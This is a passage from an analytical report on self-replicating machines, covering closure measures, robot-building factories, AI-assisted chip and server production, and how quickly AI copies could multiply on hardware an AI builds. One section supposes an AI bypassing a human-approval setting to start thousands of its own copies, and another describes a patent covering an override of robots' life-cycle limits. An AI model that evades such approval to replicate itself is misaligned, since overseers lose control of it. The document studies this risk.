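Complexity could mean the number of pieces in something, the energy needed to make it or the length of the program that controls its manufacture. If the input parts differ widely, Chirikjian recommends using the complexity of the most complicated one. A bacterium assembled from amino acids and similar molecules might score in the millions, while the robots built so far would score perhaps in the tens or hundreds.

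Those robots mostly assemble a few complex modules. The one in *Robotic self-replication* builds a working copy of itself from six subsystems. Another, described in Foresight Institute's *Self replicating robots and degrees of self replication*, is a stack of 10-centimetre cubes that swivel and connect to form a second stack. Each cube contains a microprocessor and the full set of instructions, so a stack of four would score only about 4.

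An earlier formula by Lee, Moses and Chirikjian multiplies three ratios, (C_min/C_max) × (C_total/C_ave) × (1/C_ave), where C is the complexity of a module. Six modules of complexity 10 score 0.6, while sixty modules of complexity 1, with the same total complexity, score 60. The first ratio lowers the score if one module is much more complex than another, so a designer can't put most of the complexity into a single bought part without being marked down.

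Computer chips make a big difference to such scores. Suppose a factory has a million simple parts and a thousand chips, each as complex as a billion simple parts. If the factory imports the chips, Chirikjian's ratio is about 1,000, however many of the simple parts it makes. If it makes the chips too, from inputs no more complex than a simple part, the ratio rises to about a trillion, though closure by mass might only rise from 96% to 100%.

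*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) proposes comparing how many systems of a kind will exist later if one is present now with how many will exist if none is. This measure doesn't involve parts, and the result depends on the surroundings as much as on the system. A snowshoe hare replicates well in a northern forest and badly in a desert, and a RepRap presumably does better near a hardware shop. The measure also doesn't depend on who does the work, so if people saw a RepRap, liked it and built printers in other ways, those printers would seem to raise the RepRap's score.

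### What the last 4% amounts to

Suppose a 100-tonne factory is 96% closed by mass. Its first doubling adds 100 tonnes, of which 4 must come from outside. After ten doublings it weighs 102,400 tonnes, so it has added 102,300 tonnes and imported 4% of that, or 4,092 tonnes. For a starting mass M, closure c and n doublings:

imports = (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

The tenth doubling alone takes 2,048 tonnes of imports. The imports have to double each time the factory does, so whoever supplies them can stop the growth. The NASA team roughly equated 100 tons with four Apollo missions, so the ten doublings would require more than 160 missions' worth of imports.

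A stockpile of imported parts only delays the point at which the factory must stop growing. With 100 tonnes in store, the factory can add 2,500 tonnes, which is a little under five doublings. At 99% closure it could add 10,000 tonnes. At closure c, each imported tonne allows 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new factory, so the factory can do without a supplier only at full closure.

Chirikjian would keep this bottleneck as a safety feature, because the machines could not go on replicating without the imports. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes removing it. That plan would begin with remotely controlled equipment that can make only part of what it needs, and work towards full closure and full autonomy. It would land as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years.

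A supplier's power also has limits. Refusing to sell parts stops new factories from being built, but existing ones can run until their imported parts wear out. A customer may also have other suppliers. If the imports are chips, 4 tonnes of them are probably easier to buy unnoticed than 100 tonnes of machinery.

### How much intelligence a replicator needs

Freitas and Merkle argue that a replicator needs far less computing power than an artificial intelligence. They put human-level AI at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Industrial machines need much less, and even the microscopic medical robots Freitas has proposed would need only 10³ to 10⁹. The difference in memory is less clear because the ranges overlap. Descriptions of known and proposed replicators take 10² to 10¹² bits, while estimates for the human brain run from about 10⁹ to 10²⁰.

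The NASA team allowed 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, for a description of the entire seed factory, and thought this was probably too much. The weights of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the models in the Fudan experiments, take up more than four times as much space.

Freitas and Merkle also appeal to evolution. The first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and human-level intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion. Freitas and Merkle concluded that people would probably build basic replicators long before they built an AI, and that early replicators would have no AI on board. That order now looks wrong, since AI models can do much skilled work and the lunar factory is still only a design. But the argument that replication requires little computing doesn't depend on the order.

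A better objection is that these figures cover running a replicator that somebody else designed, in surroundings the designer understood. The lunar seed's computer would have to set up a factory by itself and deal with emergencies. Chirikjian also notes that a robot's job is harder when its parts are randomly placed than when they are neatly arranged. Hein and Baxter think that a space probe able both to replicate and to communicate with extraterrestrials would need AI at or above human level, although much of that requirement may come from the communication.

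Physical replication and intelligence are separate properties. Bacteria replicate with almost no intelligence, and a language model can write good software while making none of its own hardware. An AI's test scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it could build another computer. Intelligence might help a factory increase its closure, for instance by redesigning a part to avoid an import, but the factory would still need machines that could make the new part.

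### Whether partial closure counts

Chirikjian argues that the gap between a bacterium and a robot that assembles ready-made modules is "a difference in degree rather than type". The bacterium also takes in complex molecules, and it seems more impressive partly because we can't see those molecules. Jones and colleagues add that nearly every species depends on some other species to survive and breed. Requiring full closure would therefore exclude almost all living things, which is a good reason to doubt the requirement.

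The opposing view is that a system that cannot finish a copy of itself has not replicated, however much of the copy it made. The NASA team came close to this view. It held that a factory without parts closure is not fully self-replicating, though it allowed the term "partially self-replicating". *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* is stricter, claiming that the smallest technology able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy. On that view, a factory with 96% closure is more like one part of a self-reproducing system than a complete one. But the essay also proposes an automated workshop that would turn bought inputs into a copy of itself, and it counts this as self-reproduction too.

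The import calculation supports the strict view on one point. If supplies stop, a factory with 96% closure can't complete another copy, and neither can a RepRap. But bacteria in a dish also stop multiplying when their nutrients run out. Bacteria often find nutrients in their surroundings, while somebody has to decide to sell the chips. That difference concerns control rather than how much of the copy the factory built.

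It seems more sensible to treat replication as a matter of degree and to state what the closure figure counts. But replication still requires a copy. A RepRap that has printed only household goods has not replicated at all, even though it has the same 48% closure as one that has printed the parts for ten more printers.

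## Factories where robots build robots

Few RepRap owners had much reason to print a second printer. A robot manufacturer has more reason to use its robots to build others, because they can work in its own factory. In September 2026, the press described three such factories, belonging to UBTECH and XPENG in China and Agile Robots in Germany, as places where robots build robots. All three make humanoids, which are robots with roughly human bodies.

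### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH opened its plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on September 12. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives the capacity as 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. The two figures agree if the line runs one eight-hour shift a day for about 208 days a year. The stated capacity far exceeds sales. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), and the plant could make that many in about 19 shifts at the stated pace. A line in Guangdong with the same stated capacity had already opened in March, according to CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes* (2026), although UBTECH describes its plant as the first of its kind.

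UBTECH's humanoids mostly move materials around the factory. The fullest account is 张 and 刘 (2026), *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*. Two models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, stack and unstack boxes, load parts and carry them, using cameras to adjust when a box has shifted. For final assembly, the plant uses robot arms designed to work next to people, lifting aids, driverless carts and workbenches that rotate 360 degrees. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, and a separate system feeds them in, sets the torque, drives them and records the result. So a Cruzr does not seem to put the screws into another Cruzr, though most people probably imagine this when they read the slogan "robots build robots".

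Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests, according to the company's statement, as reported in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026). At full pace, at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that robots help with testing and storage as well as manufacturing, though these robots need not be humanoids.

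The human workers' role is less clear. Gasgoo reports that the humanoids work alongside human staff but gives no numbers or tasks. People probably still guide heavy parts into place, because the plant uses lifting aids, which normally take the weight while a person steers. UBTECH's account of the plant does not list the parts it buys. The process it describes begins with boxes of material and ends with a tested robot, and no step makes a motor, a battery or a chip. Those must come from other factories, owned by UBTECH or its suppliers.

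### XPENG and Agile Robots

XPENG, a maker of electric cars, started its humanoid robot production line in Guangzhou on September 8. The first robot made there, an IRON, went through automated final assembly and walked off the line. The company says more than 80% of the line's core processes are automated, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPENG (2026) plans to begin mass production by the end of the year and deliveries in 2027.

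Business Today's *A factory run by robots?* (2026) presents XPENG's production of IRON robots as robots assembling robots. The assembling robots are presumably factory machinery, not IRONs. The first IRONs produced in quantity will go to XPENG's own shops and industrial parks to greet customers, show visitors around, carry out inspections and handle small items. People presumably do most of the core production steps that are not automated, although XPENG has not said which steps those are.

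The 80% figure is the share of the work that machines do, so it measures automation rather than closure. A production line could automate every step and still buy every part. RepRap is nearly the reverse, since it prints many of its own parts but people do all of the assembly.

XPENG seems to develop an unusual amount of its robot itself. According to CleanTechnica (2026), it claims to be the only robotics company in China with its own AI model, data infrastructure, computing power, robot body and manufacturing system. IRON runs on three of the company's Turing chips, according to 广州日报's *XPeng's humanoid robot production line goes live* (2026). But most companies that design chips pay a specialised manufacturer to produce them. If XPENG does the same, it owns the chip's design but still has to get the chips from another company.

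*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that robots at Agile Robots' factory in Munich assemble other robots, including the company's new humanoid, Agile ONE, while people assemble the hands and do the final assembly. In XPENG's humanoid, IRON, the hands have 42 of the body's 76 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. If Agile ONE is similar, people assemble the parts that provide about half of its degrees of freedom. Koetsier also says the company draws on the speed of Chinese supply chains, which implies that it buys many parts from China.

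### Musk's von Neumann machine

Elon Musk has made a much larger claim for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. In February 2026, he wrote on X that it would be the first von Neumann machine and could build a civilisation "by itself" on any planet with suitable conditions. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet*, which reported the post, explains the term as a machine that travels to other worlds and copies itself from local materials. The machine in von Neumann's lectures was much less capable, as it picked finished parts out of a container. An empty planet has no finished parts, so Optimus would need full closure, from mining ore to making processors. The NASA team could not show that its lunar factory would achieve this.

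When Musk wrote the post, Optimus was not yet building much. A month earlier, he had admitted that none of the robots were doing useful work (Electrek, 2026). *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Tesla originally planned to start low production by 2025, for use in its own factories, and high production in 2026. By January, Musk expected production to be "agonizingly slow" at first, because almost every part and step was new, and "insanely fast" later.

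Electrek reported that in early September Tesla was still converting a car line at its plant in Fremont, California, where Optimus production was due to start at about that time. The headline of TechRadar's October 24 article, *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, describes Optimus production as ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week". That would be about a million a year, or a hundred times UBTECH's stated capacity. The figure is much more likely to be a target than current output, since Tesla was still converting the line seven weeks earlier.

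Musk's claim can be read more charitably. People and their machines already produce everything in an economy, including mines and chip plants. If Optimus could one day do any manual job a person can, enough of these robots, with enough equipment, could in principle produce all of this too. Forecasts of fast-growing robot economies rely on the same reasoning. But the system of robots, mines, power stations and chip plants would then replicate as a whole. A single Optimus would be about as much of a von Neumann machine as a single factory worker is, so Musk's "by itself" would be wrong.

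### Whether AI agents can design robots

The AI inside these humanoids controls a body that human engineers designed. To make its own kind without people, a system would also need to do the engineering. Researchers at Harvard and Georgia Tech tested parts of that in *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether general-purpose coding agents can do the work of robot-learning engineers. A Polish press account, *Czy AI może stworzyć roboty na własną rękę?* (Gabiś, 2026), describes the study more broadly, as a test of whether AI can create robots on its own.

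Ma and colleagues set 51 simulated tasks in four areas: controlling a robot directly, training a control program, interpreting sensor readings, and mechanical design. An agent gets written instructions, a simulator and a time limit, but cannot search the web. In most tasks, it submits a program, a trained model or a design, which a separate program scores under conditions the agent has not seen. The overall score is the average of the four area scores, out of 100.

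OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eleven systems, with 73.4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 64.0, and the lowest score was 16.3. In one task, the agent has to write software that picks steel brackets out of a bin and puts them on a conveyor, which is similar to what the Cruzrs do in Liuzhou. GPT-6 Astra's software cleared every bracket, at about nine a minute. GPT-6 Astra was weakest at mechanical design, where it averaged 58, compared with 82 for direct control.

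The hardest part of the design work was a wheeled base that had to carry any one of three commercial robot arms and let it reach twelve points on a shelf while holding a load. All eleven systems scored zero for static stability, the margin by which the loaded robot avoids tipping over when standing still. This score is a little harsh because it counts only the worst of the three arms, so a base that was stable with two of them would still get zero. GPT-6 Astra's base earned 92% of the credit for reaching the shelf and holding the loads there without tipping, so it seems to have done the job with too little margin. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents can meet the visible objectives of a design and still miss physical consequences that depend on several parts at once.

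In the mechanical design tasks, the agents hand in a file that specifies a robot's body and a program that controls it. In von Neumann's notation, they write the description φ(X), but nobody builds the robot X. Ma and colleagues caution that success in simulation does not establish reliability in the real world. Even within the simulation, the agents designing the base received the arms, wheels and battery ready-made, and chose aluminium profiles from a catalogue. The study is fairly good evidence that current models can do some of the engineering for a robot, but it provides no evidence about whether they could obtain the parts or run the factory.

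In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project on Nvidia's research site, coding agents run trials on physical robots rather than in simulation, read the logs and rewrite the control software. This makes the robots better at their tasks but doesn't change their hardware.

### The four questions for a robot factory

The Liuzhou plant makes copies of a fixed robot design, and some of its products belong to the same Cruzr series as the robots carrying boxes there. A Cruzr working in the plant therefore helps make more Cruzrs. As far as XPENG has announced, other machines build its IRON robots, which then work in showrooms rather than helping to build more IRONs.

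A new Cruzr can carry boxes, but carrying is only one of the operations needed to make a Cruzr, so a Cruzr left alone with a complete set of parts would presumably fail the NASA team's Fertility Test. Adding more Cruzrs also wouldn't increase the plant's output for long. Suppose carrying is a fifth of the work in making a robot (UBTECH has published no figure). Even if Cruzrs did all the carrying and everyone they replaced moved to other steps, the plant could make at most 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many robots as before. For output to keep doubling, the robots would have to be able to do all of the work, or the company would have to keep adding the other workers and machines too.

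If UBTECH's humanoids did the screwdriving, their work would look much more like reproduction, but they still would not carry the description of what they were building. Von Neumann's machine gives each offspring a copy of the tape that holds that description. A robot built in Liuzhou leaves with a serial number, which lets the company trace its parts, assembly settings and test data, while the plans presumably stay in the company's computers. The robots would not obtain the parts either. The parts, electricity and staff come from outside the line, as does some of the software, which the German company Siemens developed with UBTECH.

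UBTECH's managers decide whether to make another robot, presumably based on orders. The production software schedules the work and sends materials to the right bench, and it could conceivably also order a new Cruzr whenever the plant ran short of carriers. That would automate part of the decision, but the managers would still have written the rule, and they could stop paying for parts.

### Whether the plant is the replicator

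The case for calling the whole plant a replicator is stronger than the case for any robot in it. The plant contains everything that assembles the robots. Its production software serves as a controller, and it has something like a description of itself. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH and Siemens built a full digital replica of the workshop, including its workstations, shelves and driverless carts. The plant also uses some of its own products as equipment. On Freitas and Merkle's view, having human staff does not disqualify it. UBTECH promotes the plant as a model that the rest of the industry can reproduce.

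UBTECH's Liuzhou plant makes robots, but it doesn't make the robot arms, workbenches, screwdriving systems and buildings that a second plant would need, just as River Rouge didn't make new car factories. If UBTECH keeps some of its Cruzrs to carry boxes in Liuzhou, that is manufacture for own use, and the plant grows slightly. If it sends them to a second plant, they can carry boxes there, but somebody else will have to supply nearly everything else. The digital replica doesn't change this, because engineers use it to test a layout before they move any equipment, and no machine reads it and builds a workshop. When UBTECH calls the plant reproducible, it means that people could build another.

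This reply seems right for all three plants now, but it depends on what a plant makes, which can change. Agile Robots already sells whole factory systems as well as robots. Rory Sexton, a former Apple executive who joined the company, told Koetsier that "the factory is the product". If the Munich plant made the arms, carts and benches for a second plant like itself, and its robots could install them, much of the reply would no longer apply. The second plant would be a partial copy. It would still need chips and other parts bought from elsewhere, and people to attach the hands to its first humanoid.

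## AI systems that help to build AI computers

The plants in Liuzhou, Guangzhou and Munich make robot bodies, which most AI models don't have, but every model needs a computer. An AI system that could make computers would supply the main thing that limits how many copies of it can run. No AI system can do this by itself yet, but AI already does part of the work of assembling servers and designing chips.

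### Robots that assemble server parts

In October 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, announced that robots had improved the success rates of critical assembly steps for the GB300 NVL72 (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates*, 2026). This rack of servers, which Nvidia sells for running large AI models, holds 72 graphics processors and 36 general-purpose processors.

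The robots work on test trays and don't assemble whole racks, according to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026), a Russian account of an Nvidia post called "The Machines That Make the Machines". Nvidia uses these trays to check its computing systems before they go to customers. On each tray, the robots pick up a busbar, a metal bar that carries power, set it in place and fasten it with screws at 16 points. They also plug in four cables, two with large connectors and two with small ones, into sockets that leave very little room for error.

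The robots fit the busbar successfully more than 95% of the time and take 160 seconds, against targets of 99.5% and 124 seconds. They plug in cables with 90–95% success and take about 40 seconds per cable, or about 160 seconds for four, against a target of 72 seconds. ServerNews gives no earlier success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the robots improved.

The success rate for a whole tray is lower than these rates, because each tray needs several operations to go right. If the 90–95% applies to each cable separately and failures are independent, the robots would complete the busbar and all four cables without a mistake on only about 62–77% of trays, and somebody would have to deal with the rest. Nvidia considers the technology not yet ready for mass use, partly because the robot arms have trouble coordinating when they plug in connectors.

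Nvidia chose this work because the trays' design changes often and the volumes are fairly small, so a conventional production line with fixed movements would not pay for itself. That makes it a good test for robots that have to adapt. For the same reasons, the results may not apply well to the main production line, where volumes are higher and the economics are different.

People still do much of the assembly elsewhere, sometimes with AI checking their work. *NVIDIA Case Study*, published by the inspection software company Instrumental, describes operators correcting faults such as badly routed cables on the spot after the software detects them. At Foxconn, an AI agent follows the assembly movements on GB300 circuit boards and checks them against the standard procedure. Nvidia credits the agent with a 3% improvement in the share of boards that pass first time. Nvidia also reports that Foxconn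 is applying Nvidia's robot-training software to wheeled humanoids that drive screws and handle parts with two arms.

In Nvidia's *ENPIRE* project, AI agents did more of the engineering behind such work. One task was to seat graphics processors in thin sockets on a motherboard. People first helped the agents set up a way to reset the scene and a way to detect success, which was based on a few minutes of example successes and failures. The agents then wrote and tested the robots' training code without help. They had already learned to put pins into holes, and when the researchers gave them the agents' notes from that task, they reached what the paper calls a high success rate with the processors.

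The paper gives no success rate for installing the processors. Its 99% success rate is for other tasks and allows eight retries, so it isn't comparable with Foxconn's target of 99.5%. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% with eight attempts. The attempts weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its previous failure. Still, a language model that writes the code for installing graphics processors is directly helping to build the machines that language models run on.

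None of this copies the robots or the models that control them. A finished tray can help to test other computers but can't assemble one. People also decide how many racks to make. In August, Foxconn told investors that its shipments of AI racks would more than double from the previous year, so the stock of AI computers is growing quickly.

### AI in chip design

OpenAI's Jalapeño, developed with the chip firm Broadcom, is the best-documented recent case of AI helping to design an AI chip. It is an inference chip, which runs models that are already trained. OpenAI reports that AI helped the team explore possible implementations and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. The team took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer.

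It isn't clear how much of that speed came from AI. In its June announcement, OpenAI also credited Broadcom's expertise and the joint design of hardware and software. In the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and say design work began in mid-2024. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the time its models saved "very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits, but nobody designed the same chip without the models for comparison.

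By June, early samples of Jalapeño were running an OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the laboratory, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Broadcom unveil first AI inference chip*. So OpenAI's models helped to design a chip that now runs one of OpenAI's models. This is an incomplete loop. Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

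A smaller company, Architect Labs, has given AI a larger share of the design work. According to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), two human architects wrote a specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood. The company's AI system then produced all the circuit code, tests, firmware and drivers in under two weeks. If the architects change the specification, the system can regenerate and recheck most of the design within 48 hours.

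As far as Architect Labs' announcement shows, no factory has made a Redwood chip. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure by loading a file. From measurements on the FPGA, the company projects that a Redwood chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of a small Nvidia computer. The company also reports that AI models running on Redwood found improvements to Redwood, which it calls recursive self-improvement.

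An FPGA lets an AI system change the circuits it runs on without a factory, which makes the distinction between software and hardware a little less clear. The system could copy its weights and its accelerator design to a second FPGA. But AMD would already have made that FPGA, so this is still much like inserting the fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

Improving hardware is also different from replicating it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, distinguishes getting better at a task from changing the learning process. It counts a changed process as a verified gain only if the new process produces more improvement than the old one from the same starting point and with the same resources. A similar test for Jalapeño would give two teams the same budget to design its successor, with only one team using models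 that run on Jalapeño. Even a clear gain would show that AI was improving its hardware, which it could do without producing any more of it.

In von Neumann's terms, a chip design is part of the description φ that the weights lack. An AI system that stores its weights together with the full design of its computer has much more of what a constructor needs. It doesn't have the constructor. For Jalapeño, other companies do that work:

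- Broadcom supplies much of the expertise for turning the design into silicon, as well as networking chips.
- The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. This means building up circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon.
- TSMC buys its lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit patterns, from specialist suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. Those machines need lenses, lasers and other parts from suppliers of their own.
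- Celestica builds the servers, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*.

AI has therefore increased information closure, while closure of parts and materials remains close to zero.

### A patent application for robots that build data centres

*Self-Reproducing Autonomous Robotics System for AI-Centric Infrastructure Generation*, a US patent application published in January 2026 (number 20260016834), describes a system that would carry out all of these stages itself. It claims a swarm of robots, including diggers, lifters, printers, assemblers and scouts, that mine local materials, generate power, construct data centres and "produce robotic successors". In the claimed method, the robots refine raw materials into mechanical and electronic components, assemble new robots, test them and send them out with updated instructions.

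The patent application provides almost no evidence that anyone can build such a system. The US patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants a patent, and an applicant doesn't have to build the invention first. The application describes many stages mainly as software commands. To extract ore, for example, a program sends a request that names the material, the site and the quantity. The application has more text about blockchains than about making processors, and one passage concerns property rights in the metaverse. It proposes "quantum or neuromorphic processors" for the data centres but doesn't explain how robots would make even an ordinary processor from local rock.

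The application's first claim lists data centres separately from robotic successors, so the robots reproduce and the data centres are things they make. In von Neumann's scheme, a data centre would be the by-product D. The AI agents that govern the swarm and occupy the data centres would presumably multiply too, but the application describes this as "expansion of AI-controlled operations". The claims also cover limits on the robots' life cycles, a way to override those limits, and a replication rate that depends on the available energy and materials. They don't specify who would use the override, and nothing else in them requires a person to approve the next robot.

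### Four things a workshop could make

The distinction between making copies and making things for the copies to use is easier to see on a smaller scale. Suppose the AI-run workshop buys metal, chips and whatever else it can't make, and makes four things in turn:

- (a) a replacement for a worn-out cooling pump
- (b) an extra server
- (c) an extra server, on which it starts its own model
- (d) a second workshop, with its own running copy of the AI and a full set of drawings

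| Product | NASA team's term (1980) | Self-replication for Pan and colleagues? | Self-reproduction for von Neumann? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pump | Repair | No | No |
| (b) Server | Growth | No | No |
| (c) Server running the model | Growth | Yes, if the copy is complete and separate | No |
| (d) Second workshop | Replication | Yes, if its AI is a complete and separate copy | Yes, if it can build a third |

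Pan and colleagues would not count (c) as replication if the new server merely joined the pool of computers running the original. The NASA team would classify (c) as growth whether or not the model is running, because there is still only one workshop.

In (d), the second workshop needs the drawings as much as the machines, because it could not build a third workshop without them. If the second workshop ran a different company's model, the workshop would have replicated but the original AI would not have, at least by Pan and colleagues' definition.

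Other definitions fall in between. METR's "autonomous replication and adaptation" includes acquiring resources, so (b) would be one part of it and (c) would add another. RepliBench tests obtaining computing power and replicating onto it as separate abilities. The strictest view is that only an entire economy can reproduce itself. None of the four cases counts on that view, because even the second workshop has bought its chips.

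The definitions differ most over (b) and (c), but the two differ very little in practice. Making the server might take days, but copying Qwen2.5 72B's 145 gigabytes of weights to it over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about two minutes, plus the time to load the model. Operators commonly use software that starts more instances when demand rises and spare machines are available. If the workshop's AI system had such software, (b) would turn into (c) without anyone making a further decision.

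It is also hard to tell the two apart from outside. A server running the workshop's own model looks the same as one running a weather forecast, and the same server may do both in one day. An inspector could count the servers but would need access to the software, or good records of it, to know how many copies of the AI there were.

### How quickly the copies would accumulate

The difference between (c) and (d) is much larger than the difference between (b) and (c), but it takes time to show. The following calculation compares one workshop that keeps making racks with workshops that also make more workshops. It assumes that:

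- each workshop makes one rack a week, without interruption
- every rack runs 100 instances of the model as soon as it is finished, and no rack wears out
- parts and electricity are always available
- in the second case, the number of workshops doubles at the end of every 26 weeks, without slowing the production of racks

These round numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. After t weeks, one workshop has made t racks. If the number of workshops doubles every 26 weeks, together they have made 26 × (2^(t/26) − 1) racks at the end of each 26-week period.

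| Week | Instances, one workshop | Workshops, doubling | Instances, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2,600 | 2 | 2,600 |
| 52 | 5,200 | 4 | 7,800 |
| 78 | 7,800 | 8 | 18,200 |
| 104 | 10,400 | 16 | 39,000 |

The two cases are identical for the first half-year. After two years, there are sixteen doubling workshops, and together they have made nearly four times as many racks as the single workshop. After four years, on the same assumptions, the single workshop would have produced 20,800 instances and the doubling workshops 663,000.

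The last assumption is generous, since a workshop that is building another workshop would probably make fewer racks. If it could make none, the best plan would be to build only workshops in the first year, which gives four, and only racks in the second. That produces 208 racks and 20,800 instances in two years, about half as many as in the table but twice as many as one workshop makes alone.

A shortage of imported parts would matter much more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a GB300 system as having 1.5 million parts, weighing two tons and costing $4 million, according to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*. If the workshops' racks were like this, 390 of them would contain 28,080 graphics processors and cost about $1.6 billion at Huang's price. The workshops would need nearly 15,000 of those processors in the final 26 weeks. If the supplier would sell only enough chips for one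 rack a week, sixteen workshops would make no more racks than one workshop. The number of instances would then stop doubling, even if the number of workshops kept doubling for a while.

### Whether the extra server is ordinary manufacture

There is a good case for treating (b) as ordinary manufacture. The server doesn't resemble the workshop that made it and can't make another server. It doesn't contain the AI until somebody loads the model. It can also run other programs, so the AI system could sell it to a bank. If it did, the workshop would be in the same business as Foxconn, which people don't regard as replicating itself when it ships servers.

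Counting (b) as self-replication would also make the term far too broad. OpenAI's models helped to design Jalapeño and now run on it, so they have already helped to make extra hardware for themselves. If that were self-replication, almost any use of AI in building a data centre would be too, and the term would no longer distinguish the unusual event that worries evaluators. The growth calculation also supports excluding (b). A workshop that makes only servers adds 100 instances a week however many it already has, whereas a population of replicators is supposed to grow faster as it gets larger.

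The opposing argument is that building hardware counts as part of replication because computers limit the number of copies. Weights are very easy to copy, so the number of instances of a popular model depends on how many computers its operators are willing to find. If an AI system can fill new capacity at any time, each new rack amounts to 100 more copies, since starting them takes little extra work. Bacteria are a reasonable comparison. They spend much of their lives growing before they split in two, and a biologist predicting how fast they multiply would account for that growth.

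This argument depends heavily on the words "whenever it likes". Two workshops could make identical servers in the same way, but in one a person has to approve every program that runs on them, while in the other the AI decides. Only the second fits the argument. A defender of the ordinary-manufacture view could reasonably object that whether an AI replicates itself would then depend on a permission setting in the software rather than on what the AI produces.

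That objection seems right about the word "replication", but the danger is harder to dismiss, because someone could change the setting in a few seconds or the AI could find a way around it. Within hours, 104 racks that the workshop had built under strict human approval could start running 10,400 copies. Anyone who doesn't count anything as replication until the copying begins will have very little time to react, because all the slow, visible work will already be done.

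Even if (b) counts as replication in effect, the model multiplies but the workshop doesn't, and the extra instances don't necessarily help it to make racks. If its machine tools are the bottleneck, 10,400 instances will make no more racks a week than 100 did. The extra instances might still help indirectly, by designing a faster process or earning money to buy more tools, and then the growth would begin to look like that of (d). An AI that fills the servers it makes is therefore more than a manufacturer, but it is still copying software onto hosts that it has partly built.

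## An AI economy that could sustain itself without people

The robots, servers and workshops described so far all depend on things that somebody else makes, usually including chips. One response is to consider whether the industrial system as a whole can copy itself, rather than any single machine. Worker ants rarely have offspring, but an ant colony produces queens that start new colonies. Similarly, a mine, a chip plant and a robot factory might together make everything that all three need, even if none of them could build another like itself.

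Davidson and Hadshar take this view in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly automated industry could grow. They doubt that individual robots will be able to replicate themselves. They think it more plausible that factories will make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole set is "collectively capable of self-replicating".

### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

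In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR turned this idea into a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves until they approached hard physical limits, even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

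Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar test in December 2024 as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). As ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports it, an AI passes if it could sustain civilisation by itself after all humans disappeared, given robot bodies. Buterin conceded that this would be very hard to measure. Because his test assumes the AI has robot bodies, it depends only on the AI's ability, while Cotra's also depends on what people have already built. If humans were still running the power stations when they died, an AI able to run them might still fail Cotra's test because it couldn't get enough robots there before the electricity failed.

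Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power plants, the chips and the buildings around them. They could make some extra copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but further growth would need more hardware. Making that hardware with today's technology means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips with lithography machines, and building data centres and power plants. Cotra adds that over the longer term they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

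*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI society would need to sustain itself without people, only one of which is self-replication. The paper suggests that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but this estimate is based on language models' ratings of each technology's difficulty, so it is worth little as a forecast.

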